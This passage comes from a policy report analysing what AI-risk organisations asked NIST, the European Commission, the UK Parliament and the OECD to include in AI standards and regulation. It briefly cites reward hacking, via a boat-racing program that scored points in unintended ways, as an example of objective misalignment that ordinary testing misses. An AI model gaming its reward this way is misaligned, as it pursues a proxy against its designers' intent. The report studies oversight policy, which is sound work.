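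This proposal turned the center's argument about objectives into a measurement. A recommendation algorithm can pass every ordinary test of accuracy, security and reliability while its users regret using it. The center made the same point about audits in general, asking auditors to define benefit and harm for everything a system can affect, including people's minds, and then check whether the system was beneficial. It did not specify how many users would be a "sufficiently large number" or how much harm would cause a product to fail. A ten-year study is also less suitable for an app that changes every few weeks than for a drug.

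The third proposal, responsible publication, concerned research that "enemies of the American public" could easily misuse. Companies and universities would set up committees to weigh the risk of releasing it, as universities already do for experiments on people. As a precedent, the center pointed to events of the previous few months. OpenAI had withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing fears of deceptive and abusive text, and the Partnership on AI had then rehearsed a review process with OpenAI. The center reserved judgement on whether GPT-2 was dangerous but welcomed the decision to think before publishing. It gave no rule for when a committee should decide against release.

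It also asked that people other than the builders assess important systems, a practice it took from the "red teams" and "blue teams" of cybersecurity. It suggested international standards for tracking the manufacture and distribution of AI hardware, to make it harder for malicious actors to assemble enough to threaten the country.

### Why the market would not ask for safety standards

The Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019), with the two Leverhulme researchers, first addressed how NIST would identify which standards were needed. Companies support a standard when customers demand it, when it helps their reputation, or when it protects them in court or with insurers. These incentives are strongest for standards connected with a sale. Safety in early research has little connection to sales, so the signatories warned that demand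 from companies would understate the need for standards there. They wrote that this need would go unmet without more government involvement.

The reasoning is sound, but it shows only the direction of the error, and the signatories did not estimate how large the gap was. They wanted to keep the existing system, in which companies lead and government takes part. They called current federal policy on standards "adequate" and wanted agencies to fill the gap through research funding and purchasing requirements.

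They offered five ideas for standards:

- **Certificates for robust training.** Machine-learning models are often overconfident about inputs unlike those they trained on, whether the difference is accidental or an attacker's work. Developers would train systems by set procedures and run specialised tests that guarantee some resistance to such inputs.
- **Levels of explainability.** A scale would show who can understand an explanation (a user, any trained researcher or only the developer), how complete it is, how easy it is to obtain, and whether it describes what the algorithm did or rationalises the result afterwards.
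- **Explanations in the language of the field.** A bank's system would explain itself in the terms of finance and a hospital's in those of medicine, using vocabularies that already exist.
- **A safety standard for the development process.** Before implementing a system, researchers would complete a checklist recording a precise specification, the steps taken to make the system robust, and the methods of assurance. Another version would sort projects by risk and set practices for each level.
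- **Machine-readable declarations.** Developers would publish statements in a fixed format that other software could read, including one on side effects and one on compliance with safety standards.

The safety process standard would apply during research and development, not only when a product reaches the market. It would also require a written specification, where a gap between the stated objective and the intended one would show up. The summary at the front leaves this standard out, though it lists the idea about the language of the field twice, as items three and four.

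The letter uses "side effects" to mean changes that a system causes while pursuing its goal but that its designers did not intend. For example, a robot told only to carry a box across a room might knock over a vase in its path. Developers would list in the proposed declaration the kinds of side effect they had considered and how they had adjusted the system's incentives in response. The declaration would be much narrower and more technical than the essay the center at Berkeley had requested on what a product might do to society. That would make it easier to standardise, though methods for measuring side effects were still new.

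Another of their examples, a mapping service that must declare whether sponsors influence its routes, also concerns the system's objective, though it looks trivial next to the rest. The user wants the best route, but a sponsored system partly serves the sponsors' interests. A committee could have written that declaration straight away, because the developer already knows whether sponsors influence the routes.

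To support the underlying research, the signatories proposed a National Testbed for AI within NIST. It would combine expertise from NIST's robotics, systems engineering, privacy, cybersecurity and information-access groups, and give academic and company researchers data and computing power. The signatories also wanted the government to signal in its federal plan that its contracts would later require compliance with standards, and suggested help for small firms that might struggle with the cost.

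### Forecasts and a place to test safety

In its response to NIST, OpenAI (2019) first asked for a standard for forecasts. It argued that governments and companies rely on predictions when making decisions about AI, but have little basis for choosing between forecasters who disagree. It cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that many pundits did no better than chance.

OpenAI said a well-formed prediction describes an event that observers can recognise without dispute, gives a probability, and has a deadline. Its example was a 5% chance that Bashar al-Assad would cease to be president of Syria before 1 January 2020. A forecaster builds a track record by scoring well on many predictions in the same area. One measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), where lower is better. Assad was still in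 office on that date, so the forecast scored 0.05², or 0.0025. If he had left office, it would have scored 0.95², or about 0.90. A committee could have drafted this standard more easily than anything else in the three submissions. It would have been less useful for the long-range questions that AI-risk organisations care about most, because a forecast about 2040 adds nothing to a track record until 2040.

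OpenAI defined safety broadly, to include preventing physical harm, making systems check with people before critical decisions, and providing assurance that increasingly powerful systems would act on the human values that developers or operators had given them. This last part is close to what this report calls alignment, but it differs from Berkeley's assistance game, in which the machine starts out unsure of those values and learns them. OpenAI's definition also does not specify what should happen if a developer's values conflict with those of users or the public.

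OpenAI proposed an AI Safety Testbed at NIST with a dedicated computing cluster, a small robotics facility and a suite of software tests open to everyone. It said some of the tests might eventually come from a research project, then unpublished, in which a program would have to learn a task in hazardous simulated worlds without causing damage along the way. A factory might one day require a system to pass a standard set of these simulations before installation. OpenAI acknowledged that this lay in the future, and told NIST that technical groups did not yet agree on what would count as a standard for assuring the safety of an AI system.

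The table classifies the three submissions' specific proposals for standards and test facilities. It leaves out their general calls for research funding, purchasing rules and international work.

| Request | Concerns | Could a standards body have drafted from it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Center for Human-Compatible AI** | | |
| Assistance games as a basis for design | Objective | No, the theory was unfinished |
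| Audits of benefit and harm | Objective | In part, but auditors would have to define both terms |
| Published deliberation of side effects | Objective, process | In part, as a reporting template |
| User cohort audits | Objective | In part, but with no threshold for users or harm |
| Responsible publication | Process | In part, as a review procedure without a test |
| Separate teams to build and assess | Process | Yes |
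| **Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity** | | |
| Certificates for robust training | Robustness | In part, from research methods that needed more work |
| Levels of explainability | Process | Yes |
| Explanations in the language of the field | Process | Yes |
| Safety standard for the development process | Objective, robustness, process | Yes, starting from the checklist |
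| Declaration of sponsors' influence | Objective | Yes |
| Declaration of side effects | Objective | In part, the format but not all the measurements |
| Declaration of compliance with safety standards | Process | No, those standards had to come first |
| National Testbed | Process | No, it is a facility |
| **OpenAI** | | |
| Forecasting standards | Process | Yes |
| Simulated worlds for safe exploration | Objective, robustness | Not yet |
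| AI Safety Testbed | Process | No, it is a facility |

Eight of the 17 requests at least partly concern a system's objective, so these organisations raised their central worry even in a consultation on technical standards. But a committee could have started drafting from only two of those eight, compared with four of the other nine. Although judging one or two requests differently would narrow the gap, the reason for it is fairly clear. Nobody in 2019 had an accepted way to measure whether a system's objective matched what people wanted.

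### Ten edits to the July draft

The Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019) and the same two researchers responded again in July and proposed ten changes to NIST's draft plan. They marked the first five as major and the rest as minor.

| | Change requested | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add an appendix naming the standards, and the bodies writing them, behind two summary tables | Process |
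| 2 | Delete a sentence leaving it to system owners to decide which risks to accept | Process |
| 3 | Note that work on standards for ethics, governance and privacy is under way | Process |
| 4 | Stop tying ethical considerations in standards to the degree of risk | Process |
| 5 | Say that standards should support robust, secure and safe systems throughout their life cycles | Robustness |
| 6 | Add fairness and accountability to the features of trustworthy AI | Process |
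| 7 | Add security to the purposes of testing | Robustness |
| 8 | Have auditing tools record the broader consequences of using a system | Objective |
| 9 | Refer to buying "safe and trustworthy" products | Process |
| 10 | Call for a "principled, but flexible" approach to standards in regulation and purchasing | Process |

The sixth fits the coding badly, since fairness can concern a system's objective as well as the people responsible for it. The second matters most for AI risk. If an owner alone decides how much risk to accept, other people exposed to the danger have no say. The signatories gave the example of self-driving cars, whose makers already have to follow regulations and standards. They had made the same argument about markets in June, and now used it to propose deleting one sentence.

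The template required exact wording, so NIST could have copied in nine of the ten changes directly. The other, an appendix, would have needed some research. The changes would have been much less useful to a standards body, since most only altered how a federal plan described standards. The seventh and eighth did specify something to test or record, but included no method for doing so.

When NIST asked for changes to its draft plan, the signatories did not repeat their most concrete suggestions from before the draft, which were June's five ideas for standards and the National Testbed. NIST's template made it awkward to propose a whole new standard, although the signatories did propose an appendix. They may also have judged that a short plan for federal agencies was the wrong place for technical detail.

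CSET (2019) answered the May request with comments on topics including the need for standards and the challenges to US leadership. In July, CSET urged NIST to include a National AI Testbed in the final plan, partly to give researchers secure access to models with both helpful and harmful uses. It also asked for more federal funding for basic safety research, more work with international standards bodies, and a preference for standards that specify a result over those that prescribe a technique. These recommendations all concerned process and included no text for a standard.

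CSET also offered some evidence for the market argument. It said that efforts including the MLPerf benchmarks, an early industry initiative, had focused mainly on issues such as interoperability and training performance rather than safety and security. It blamed pressure to sell products quickly and the weak technical foundations of safety research. Although CSET wanted safety standards, it wrote that these foundations were so incomplete that effective standards would need more research first. This supports the table's low marks for draftability.

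### The White House memorandum and the security commission

The Future of Life Institute and partners also commented on the White House's draft memorandum in 2020 (comment 0081 in docket OMB-2020-0003), but that comment was not coded for this report. OMB (2020) had asked agencies to consider ways to reduce barriers to the development and adoption of AI, which left less room to propose new safeguards than NIST's 18 topics did. In a later submission to NIST, the Future of Life Institute quoted OMB's guidance on the risk that a system's pursuit of its defined goals "may diverge" from human intent. The quotation shows that the institute valued the passage but does not establish that it had asked OMB to include it.

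The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Future of Life Institute and Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence made the fullest statement of these concerns to a US body in *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020). The comments, dated 30 September, went to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory commission created by Congress. The commission's call is not among the seven consultations in this report's main series, so the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's response rate is zero even though it responded to this call. The contact for the submission was the institute's adviser Jared Brown, who had been the Future of Life Institute's contact for the joint letter to NIST a year earlier.

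The three organisations named a mismatch between "AI objective functions and human goals" as one way that AI could fail in power grids, nuclear command systems and other complex systems. They also told the commission that artificial general intelligence might arrive in the coming years or decades, and that government forecasters should pay it particular attention because of its "tremendous risk and uncertainty". The 2019 joint letter had said only that increasingly capable systems could pose serious risks.

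Most of their 16 recommendations concerned government. They asked for National Security Council staff to work on AI, an executive order on autonomous weapons, emergency lines of communication with rival powers, regular talks on AI safety with allies and competitors, more money for safety research, and safety standards in military purchasing. They also asked for research on pandemics and climate change, which has little to do with controlling AI.

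Only one of the 16 recommendations dealt directly with how a system performs. The organisations asked the Department of Defense to test autonomous systems for unlikely but catastrophic failures, such as an accidental escalation of a conflict, with special attention to how several systems interact. Part of this robustness request resembles a technical standard, because it lists the failures to look for and suggests periodic outside review, but it does not specify how rare a failure testers should be able to detect. None of the recommendations proposed a test for the mismatch between objectives and human goals, which the organisations had listed among the causes of failure.

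## What did they ask the European Commission and the UK Parliament to include?

The European Commission was preparing a law, which can keep a product off the market or make its producer pay for harm, whereas NIST had asked for ideas about voluntary technical standards. The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 already contained rules for risky uses of AI, so the AI-risk organisations mostly defended those rules and tried to extend them to dangers the Commission had left out.

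### What the White Paper proposed

The Commission wanted binding requirements only for "high-risk" uses of AI. To count as high-risk, a use normally had to meet two conditions. It had to be in a sector where, given the usual activities there, "significant risks can be expected to occur", and the AI had to be used in that sector in such a way that "significant risks are likely to arise". The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Consultation on the European Commission’s White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) criticises both phrases.

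The list initially covered health care, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as border control, the courts and social security. Software that orders food for a hospital canteen, being used in health care, would presumably meet the first condition but not the second. A few uses would count as high-risk in any sector, including recruitment and remote identification of people by their faces or other bodily features.

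Belfield and colleagues quoted the proposed requirements at length in their response. Developers would have to train a high-risk system on data broad enough to cover dangerous situations, keep records of the data and the programming, and explain what the system could and could not do. The system would have to be accurate and withstand errors and attacks. It would also need human oversight, which could mean that a person approves each decision, reviews decisions afterwards or can stop the system while it runs. Designers could also build in limits, such as making a driverless car stop when visibility is poor.

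A high-risk system would go through a conformity assessment before sale, to check that it meets legal requirements. Independent testing centres would take part in these assessments, and systems that learn from experience might need several. Makers of other systems would face no new obligations but could join a voluntary labelling scheme.

European law treats many dangerous products this way, but the approach doesn't suit alignment well. The program in the boat-racing game was meant to score points, so it would have passed any test of whether it did its job. To find the problem, an assessor would have had to notice that points were the wrong thing to reward.

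### Products that keep learning after sale

The Future of Life Institute made ten recommendations, and its most detailed ones concerned systems that keep learning from new data while in use. A check before sale assesses such a product only as it is at the time of the check. The institute accepted that these products were not yet common, but thought it would be negligent to revise the law without covering them.

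It distinguished systems that learn centrally from those that learn individually. A voice assistant may learn through one central model, which the company can inspect and correct for all its customers at once. A cleaning robot may learn on its own, perhaps because its owner has disconnected it from the network for privacy. Each robot then adapts to one office, and the maker sees little of what it has learned.

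The institute wanted the law to make producers resubmit these systems for assessment. Officials would set the interval at the first assessment, based on how much new data the system was likely to take in, how far its surroundings differed from those it was trained in, and whether someone might tamper with it. For the separate robots, the institute suggested making anonymous audits of a random sample a condition of sale. Alternatively, the customer could take over the legal duty to keep a high-risk system safe. The institute acknowledged that both ideas needed more research.

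Random audits would find a common fault more easily than a rare one. If one robot in 1,000 has learned something dangerous, an audit of 100 robots has only about a 10% chance of including such a robot. This is a weakness for an organisation worried about unlikely disasters, although audits would still be better than having no information.

Two other recommendations dealt with liability. The institute argued that producers of self-learning systems should not have the "development risk defence", which lets a producer avoid paying for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available when the product went on sale. It reasoned that everyone knows such systems can develop in unforeseen ways, so producers can foresee that this might happen.

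This argument conflates knowing that a system may develop some fault with being able to discover the particular fault that later hurts someone. A company's lawyers would surely insist on the difference. The institute's practical points are stronger. A software update usually costs much less than a recall, and some member states, such as Finland and Luxembourg, had no such defence in their law.

The institute also wanted to restrict the defence that a defect arose only after the customer received the product. Because these products are valuable for their ability to learn, it thought producers should be liable for what the products learn. It made exceptions for customers who cut a system off from safety updates, refuse an audit or deliberately train the system to do harm. Separately, it recommended that producers remain liable for software sold without a device, whether or not the Commission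 decided that such software counted as a product. EU liability law left this unclear because it defined a product as a movable object.

Producers would also have a duty to monitor their systems after sale by testing them, following new safety research, running hotlines and paying outsiders who found faults. The institute pointed to a similar duty in German law and to the European Medicines Agency's system for tracking drug side effects. The drug comparison is apt because drug regulators also approve products whose rarer harms appear only once many people use them.

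To support these proposals, the Future of Life Institute cited its open letter, *Apply Foresight in a Meaningful Regulatory Approach to AI*, which backed a "future-oriented" approach to the effects of AI on the rights and safety of EU citizens. It said many leading AI researchers and policy experts had signed the letter, but the submission does not give the number of signatories. The signatures supported the general case for foresight, but a researcher could favour foresight without wanting to take a liability defence away from producers.

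### Harm from a goal achieved too well

The institute stated the alignment problem most clearly in its recommendation on harm to society. It wrote that AI can do damage "precisely because an AI system is so effective at carrying out its goals". It asked the Commission to monitor for harm from systems that achieve their goals "too well", such as by maximising clicks. It cited the passage in the draft White House memorandum about goals that diverge from human intent, to show the Commission that another government had already accepted the point.

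The institute asked the Commission to consider effects on society, as well as on individuals, in the White Paper. An algorithm might lead each user to buy one unnecessary piece of clothing a year, or make each user slightly less keen to vote. No single user could show an injury, but the total effect across a large population might be extreme. The institute therefore wanted the high-risk category to include applications that could spread disinformation widely or manipulate the behaviour of groups.

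Officials could add this category to their list, but assessors would still not know how to find the harm, and the institute itself wrote that the effect on one user might be "impossible to measure". The long-term studies of users that the Center for Human-Compatible AI had proposed to NIST would have partly solved this problem.

The institute also objected to having only two categories, high-risk and everything else. Companies would first lobby to make the high-risk category small and then argue that their own products fell outside it. It recommended looking at a scheme from Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which had five levels:

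| Level | Potential for harm | What the law would require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Nothing beyond existing law |
| 2 | Some | Measures such as a published risk assessment |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Additional measures such as approval before use |
| 4 | Serious | Additional measures such as continuous official oversight |
| 5 | Untenable | A partial or complete ban |

The institute used the fifth level to address its gravest concern. It wrote that as AI advanced, "a lack of human control and predictable AI alignment with goals" might make bans necessary. No other 2020 submission on the White Paper discussed here gave lack of alignment as a possible reason to prohibit a system. However, the institute wrote only one conditional sentence about the idea and did not suggest how a regulator could tell whether a system's alignment was too unpredictable for the system to be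 allowed.

Three recommendations about conflicts of interest came closer to something an official could check. A company that replaced a financial adviser or a doctor with an AI system would owe the customer the same legal duties as before. Where no such duty existed, the producer would have to disclose any conflict of interest, for example if a mapping service steered drivers past certain businesses. The joint letter to NIST had used nearly the same example a year earlier.

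The third proposal was to include "loyalty" in conformity assessments. Following a 2020 paper on AI loyalty, the Future of Life Institute defined a system as loyal if its design minimises and reveals conflicts of interest and puts users' interests first. Its example of disloyalty was a teaching program that appears to choose the most useful articles for a student but actually promotes its sponsors' opinions on nicotine or taxes.

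The submission's closest thing to an alignment test for products is loyalty, and a producer already knows whether its product is loyal. But this test only catches misalignment that someone created on purpose. It would have missed the problem with the boat-racing program, which had no hidden sponsor and whose behaviour surprised its makers. A perfectly loyal system could also serve its user at other people's expense.

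The institute's remaining recommendation concerned voluntary labels. It doubted that enough companies would take part in a labelling scheme, noting that Google had told the Commission it would "rather not" have one.

### Rare disasters and the definition of risk

The Centre for the Governance of AI, part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sent 16 recommendations in June 2020. The comparison of participation counts only two White Paper responses. This submission is a third, so the comparison should also list the Future of Humanity Institute as a respondent. The three submissions make up about 0.25% of the 1,215 contributions. The response rates calculated from the three complete lists stay the same, but the core list's rate, which includes both European consultations, rises from 27% to 30%.

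The centre first asked the Commission to define risk as a function of the likelihood and severity of a harmful event. The two conditions for high-risk uses included the words "expected" and "likely". Catastrophes are usually unlikely, so a regulator who took those words literally could overlook the systems capable of causing one. The centre pointed out that the Commission's own guide to assessing product risks already combined likelihood and severity.

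An invented example with two systems in the energy sector shows the difference. One is software that reads household meters and sometimes sends out wrong bills. The other helps to control the cooling of a nuclear reactor. The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them:

| System | Chance of serious failure in a year | Harm from a failure | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
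| Meter reading | 1 in 2 | €200,000 | €100,000 |
| Reactor cooling | 1 in 100,000 | €100 billion | €1,000,000 |

The meter software will probably fail within a year or two, while nobody would expect the cooling system to fail. A regulator who considered only likelihood would pick the meter software, but multiplying the likelihood of each failure by its severity makes the cooling system ten times as risky.

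The result depends heavily on the chance of a cooling failure, which can hardly be estimated from experience. If the true chance were 1 in 10 million, the product would drop to €10,000, a tenth of the figure for the meters. Even if 50 plants ran the system for 20 years without an accident, that record would barely help distinguish the two failure rates, because its probability would be about 99% at the higher rate and 99.99% at the lower one. The centre asked for "a function of" likelihood and severity, which does not have to be a product. A regulator could, for instance, treat every system capable of killing thousands of people as high-risk, whatever its estimated chance of failure.

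Belfield and colleagues saw less need for a change because they thought the Commission's approach already accounted for both severity and likelihood. They listed nuclear plant operations among the high-risk uses in energy. But they described high-risk areas as those where severe harm is "so probable" that only conformity assessments could protect people, which is close to the reading that worried their Oxford colleagues. Officials would probably have classed a reactor as high-risk under either wording. The definition matters more for a system whose worst failure is both unlikely and unfamiliar, as any failure of a much more advanced AI would be.

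The Centre for the Governance of AI also saw a problem with sorting AI systems by sector. A cybersecurity tool may work in banks, hospitals and power stations, and a personal assistant may answer questions about almost anything. Such a product could escape scrutiny because it did not belong to a single sector, even though it posed more risks than a specialised one. The centre gave examples of AI becoming more general, including GPT-3, a new language model from OpenAI. AI-risk organisations had long been concerned about general systems, and the centre now presented this concern as a matter of legal uncertainty.

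The centre also wanted systems used on a larger scale to face more oversight, other things being equal. The White Paper addressed the risk of "a given use", but the total harm also depends on how many people use a system and how often. If an application does each user harm equivalent to losing 10 cents a year, the total is €30 for 300 users and €3 million for 30 million. The centre added that taking scale into account could spare small companies some regulation.

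The centre agreed that recommendation algorithms might harm society by damaging public debate, even if they injured no one in particular, and it wanted the Commission to consider such harm. But it warned that the cause was hard to establish, citing a 2019 study that did not support the many press reports that YouTube's algorithm led people to ever more radical videos. The Center for Human-Compatible AI had not shown this caution when it wrote to NIST about social media.

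The centre also asked for tests that reproduce the connected environment in which a system will run, because systems that are safe separately can be dangerous together. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms reacted to one another and the US stock market briefly lost about a trillion dollars in value. Automatic trading halts, introduced after the crash of 1987, helped prices recover. The centre feared that a similar chain reaction in defence or cybersecurity might be irreversible.

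The centre also wanted a shared database of AI incidents, meaning cases of unexpected and potentially harmful behaviour. Companies have a reason to keep such cases to themselves, so the centre suggested anonymity, legal duties to report and payments for reports. Regulators could use the database to learn how systems commonly fail and adjust the rules. They could learn little from it about kinds of failure that have never happened, so it would help more with everyday AI risks than with catastrophic ones.

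Five of the 16 recommendations were international. They included expert meetings modelled on the Pugwash Conferences, where American and Soviet scientists met during the Cold War, and a European research centre open to other countries. Three more were for research funding, because testing methods for AI were not yet good enough to support the proposed mandatory assessments. The Centre for the Governance of AI quoted a RAND report that described the state of such testing as "nowhere close" to ensuring safety.

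The centre hardly used the word "alignment" in its usual sense. It used "misalignment" to describe a company's virtual assistant recommending the company's own products over better ones, and asked for disclosure of such conflicts. It mentioned superintelligence only in the title of a paper, cited in a footnote to a sentence about leaving room in the law for further developments. A reader who knew the Oxford group's work would recognise its concerns throughout, but a Commission official could have read the text as ordinary advice on regulating risky products.

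### Keeping the independent assessment

Belfield and colleagues worried most that the Commission would back down from what it had already proposed. Their key recommendation was to keep independent conformity assessments for high-risk systems and "not water it down". Seven of their 28 recommendations asked the Commission to keep something.

They gave several reasons why companies should not assess themselves. Developers know their own systems but are often not experts in the risks, and separate testing centres could build up that expertise. They also said self-assessment had failed before, and cited Volkswagen, Boeing, Google and Amazon. Finally, they argued that small firms would suffer if each had to build its own assessment system. This argument is less convincing on its own, because an outside assessment also costs money. However, they wanted the centres to advise small firms as well as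 pass or fail them.

The researchers opposed any exemption for systems already in use when the law took effect. They accepted some confidential trials of new systems, but only if a testing centre was involved, because a trial in a hospital or on a road can hurt people too.

The White Paper would have made developers document their data and methods. Belfield and colleagues' most distinctive request was that developers also document the computing resources used to build, test and validate each system. They argued that computing power drives AI progress about as much as data and algorithms do. They also argued that these records would help auditors detect concealment, because a company with far more computing power than its reported projects needed may have unreported projects.

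They also wanted records of incidents, including "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, as the boat-racing program did. This was the closest they came to naming the alignment problem. When they quoted the White Paper's demand for documents on a system's programming, they put "objective function, weights" in brackets. An assessor could have compared the written objective with what the developer said the product was for, then checked the incident records for signs that the two had diverged. The researchers did not describe this procedure, but the records they proposed would have made it possible.

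They also proposed requiring a system to stop if its inputs or outputs fell outside limits set in advance. They thought that detecting errors and correcting them later was inadequate in areas where mistakes are hard to reverse. The rule is easy to test, and it would contain many failures without requiring anyone to understand them. But a system can pursue a bad objective while staying within the limits. For instance, every video that a recommendation algorithm shows may be acceptable, while the sequence keeps someone watching all night.

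The group was unusually sceptical about human oversight. People who supervise a system that is nearly always right tend to stop checking it, and so miss the rare error that matters. The supervisor then serves mainly as someone to blame. The group noted that better average performance would make the problem worse, because operators would be even less prepared for a failure. It suggested having a person review a random sample of outputs, and limiting a system's speed or autonomy when it operates outside the conditions it was designed for.

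Two more requests were meant to close loopholes. Companies sometimes sell a service as AI when poorly paid people do much of the work, and the researchers wanted the rules to cover these services too. They also wanted the requirements to cover suppliers of general-purpose components, since a testing centre might need to inspect the component itself rather than the product built around it.

The researchers did not use the word "alignment" in their 2020 response. A year later, when there was a draft law to amend, most of the same group commented on what became the EU AI Act. Clarke and colleagues asked for the article on robustness, already a product requirement in the draft, to include a sentence on measures "to ensure specification, assurance and alignment". They did not say there how to test for alignment.

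The three White Paper submissions overlapped a good deal:

| Request | Future of Life Institute | Centre for the Governance of AI | Belfield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks after sale on systems that keep learning | Yes, at set intervals | Yes | Yes |
| More than two levels of risk | Yes | Only in a footnote | Yes |
| Harm to society as well as to individuals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More scrutiny for widely used systems | Implied | Yes | Yes |
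| Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Yes | Yes | No |
| Professional duties for AI that replaces professionals | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cover for general or multi-sector systems | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tests of systems that interact | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shared incident database | No, but monitoring by producers | Yes | Yes |
| Records of computing power | No | No | Yes |

Some of the overlap is word for word. Both the Future of Life Institute and Belfield and colleagues wrote that a professional's duties should be "reciprocated by the responsible agent making use of the AI system", and that more levels of risk would allow "more precise and targeted regulatory interventions". The drafters very likely shared text or worked from a common source, as is normal in lobbying. The Commission therefore should not have treated the agreement between these responses as entirely independent support.

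### Advice on the draft ethics guidelines

The Cambridge researchers had already written to the EU in the winter of 2018–19 about the High-Level Expert Group's draft ethics guidelines, which had no legal force. In *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Avin and Belfield wrote "from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk", which is a reason to count the centre itself as a respondent, not only its researchers.

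They asked the group to treat robustness and safety as separate requirements. A robust system copes with errors and resists attack, while a safe one does not harm its users, other resources or the environment. They compared a trustworthy system to a bridge, which nobody would trust unless it was reliable, withstood attack and was safe for the people crossing it and for its surroundings. The comparison helps to explain why product-safety language suited these organisations, since engineers already accept strict checks on bridges. But a bridge's purpose is clear, so that language leaves out the alignment problem, which begins when the people who build a system have specified the wrong purpose.

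The expert group had invited suggestions for further methods, and Avin and Belfield sent 15. Most came from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report they had written with 24 other experts about how criminals, terrorists and hostile states might use AI, so the suggestions dealt mainly with attackers. Developers could hire "red teams" to attack their systems, report weaknesses privately before publishing them, and weigh the risks of releasing sensitive research. Chip makers could build in features that prevent copying or help auditors. Providers could offer a powerful system only as an online service, which would let them limit how fast people used it and ban harmful uses.

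One technical suggestion was formal verification, in which programmers prove mathematically that software meets its written specification. Such a proof would not reveal errors in the specification itself. The method had already worked for a compiler and for the core of an operating system. A year after this suggestion, the Centre for the Governance of AI told the Commission that formal verification could not yet be applied to machine-learning systems.

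The submission also raised the possibility of monitoring hardware, skilled people, code and data, as governments monitor the materials for nuclear weapons. In 2020 the Cambridge group made a much narrower request to the Commission, asking that each developer be required to record the computing power used for a high-risk product. An ordinary inspector could enforce this requirement.

The text mentions neither alignment nor the loss of human control. Avin and Belfield even recommended moving away from both the "robot apocalypse" story and the opposite story, in which automation brings only benefits. They preferred to describe AI as a technology with good and bad uses. That advice may have been a sensible tactic with officials who thought of existential risk as science fiction, but it directed attention to people who misuse AI and away from systems that go wrong without anyone misusing them.

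### Evidence to the House of Lords

In 2016 four organisations, including the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, gave joint written evidence to a parliamentary inquiry on robotics and AI, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016). On 19 July 2017, the day the Lords committee opened its call for evidence, two cross-party parliamentary groups met to discuss how to make AI "safe for humans". The APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* lists Bostrom and Avin on the programme.

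In *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, Beard (2017) summarised his answer in three parts. First, he asked the committee to consider who would receive the benefits of AI as well as how large they would be. Second, in answer to the committee's question about ethics, he raised the possibility that future advances could "pose catastrophic risk". Third, he discussed what governments might do to reduce the risks and warned that they could also make the problem worse.

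Beard's summary states the catastrophic stakes more openly than any of the three responses to the White Paper, but it is much less specific about the remedy. It does not mention alignment or propose product requirements to address the danger. This is partly because the Lords had published no draft for witnesses to amend. The Leverhulme Centre sent its own evidence, written mainly by its director, Stephen Cave, with help from staff at both Cambridge centres, as Beard noted.

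The Future of Humanity Institute's written evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence was explicit about the long-term safety of AI and offered help with policy, according to *Artificial Intelligence?*, The Entrepreneurs Network's commentary on the committee's report. The commentary also claims that Bostrom did not go into the risks when he appeared in person. The committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* records that he shared the session with two computer scientists, Wendy Hall and Michael Wooldridge, and that the three answered the inquiry's first eight questions. If the commentary is right, the setting may be part of the reason, because the peers decided what to ask in the committee room, while an organisation submitting written evidence could choose which questions to answer and how much space to give them.

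## What part did they have in the OECD, UNESCO and IEEE texts?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute did not respond to any of the three consultations that have complete lists of respondents. But its chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, co-chaired a committee on the safety of very advanced AI at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), according to biographies from the Future of Life Institute (2019). The committee had its own chapter in IEEE's ethics guidance, which a count of written comments would miss.

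People who comment on a draft have to work with headings and definitions that someone else chose, while members of the drafting group can propose headings, hear objections and reword sentences before the public sees them. A finished text rarely shows who suggested what, so the members' successes and failures are equally hard to trace. A seat in the group therefore shows that an organisation had the chance to influence a text, but not whether it used that chance.

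### The OECD's invited experts

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted its AI Principles at a ministerial meeting in May 2019. The principles are not legally binding, but all 36 member countries and six others adopted them, and G20 leaders committed to similar principles the next month, as an OECD official explained in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2019* (2019).

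According to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the committee on digital policy agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's final paper into a draft of the Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies and approved it at a special meeting on 14–15 March.

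The note describes this process as participatory but mentions no invitation to the public, and no open call has turned up elsewhere. There probably wasn't one, since a passage meant to show how inclusive the process was would surely have mentioned it. The OECD did invite public comment that year on another AI text, a primer on AI in the public sector, which readers could comment on in a shared online document or send back as an edited copy (*Deadline Extended*, 2019). For the AI Principles, it seems organisations outside the group had no consultation to respond to, so a response rate would be meaningless.

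The OECD listed 55 members of the expert group. It sorted them by delegation and grouped 13 people of very different kinds as "invited experts", so this table regroups them by organisation.

| Kind of member | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Government delegations, including two people from the European Commission | 33 | 60.0% |
| Business | 7 | 12.7% |
| Universities and research institutes | 5 | 9.1% |
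| Civil society, other than AI-risk organisations | 3 | 5.5% |
| AI-risk organisations, core list | 0 | 0% |
| AI-risk organisations, wider list only | 3 | 5.5% |
| Trade unions | 2 | 3.6% |
| Technical and professional bodies | 1 | 1.8% |
| Other international organisations | 1 | 1.8% |
| **Total** | **55** | |

Government delegations included some people who were not officials. Japan, for example, sent two professors. The business count includes Michel Morvan, who ran both a company and a research institute. Moving him to another category would change both counts by one.

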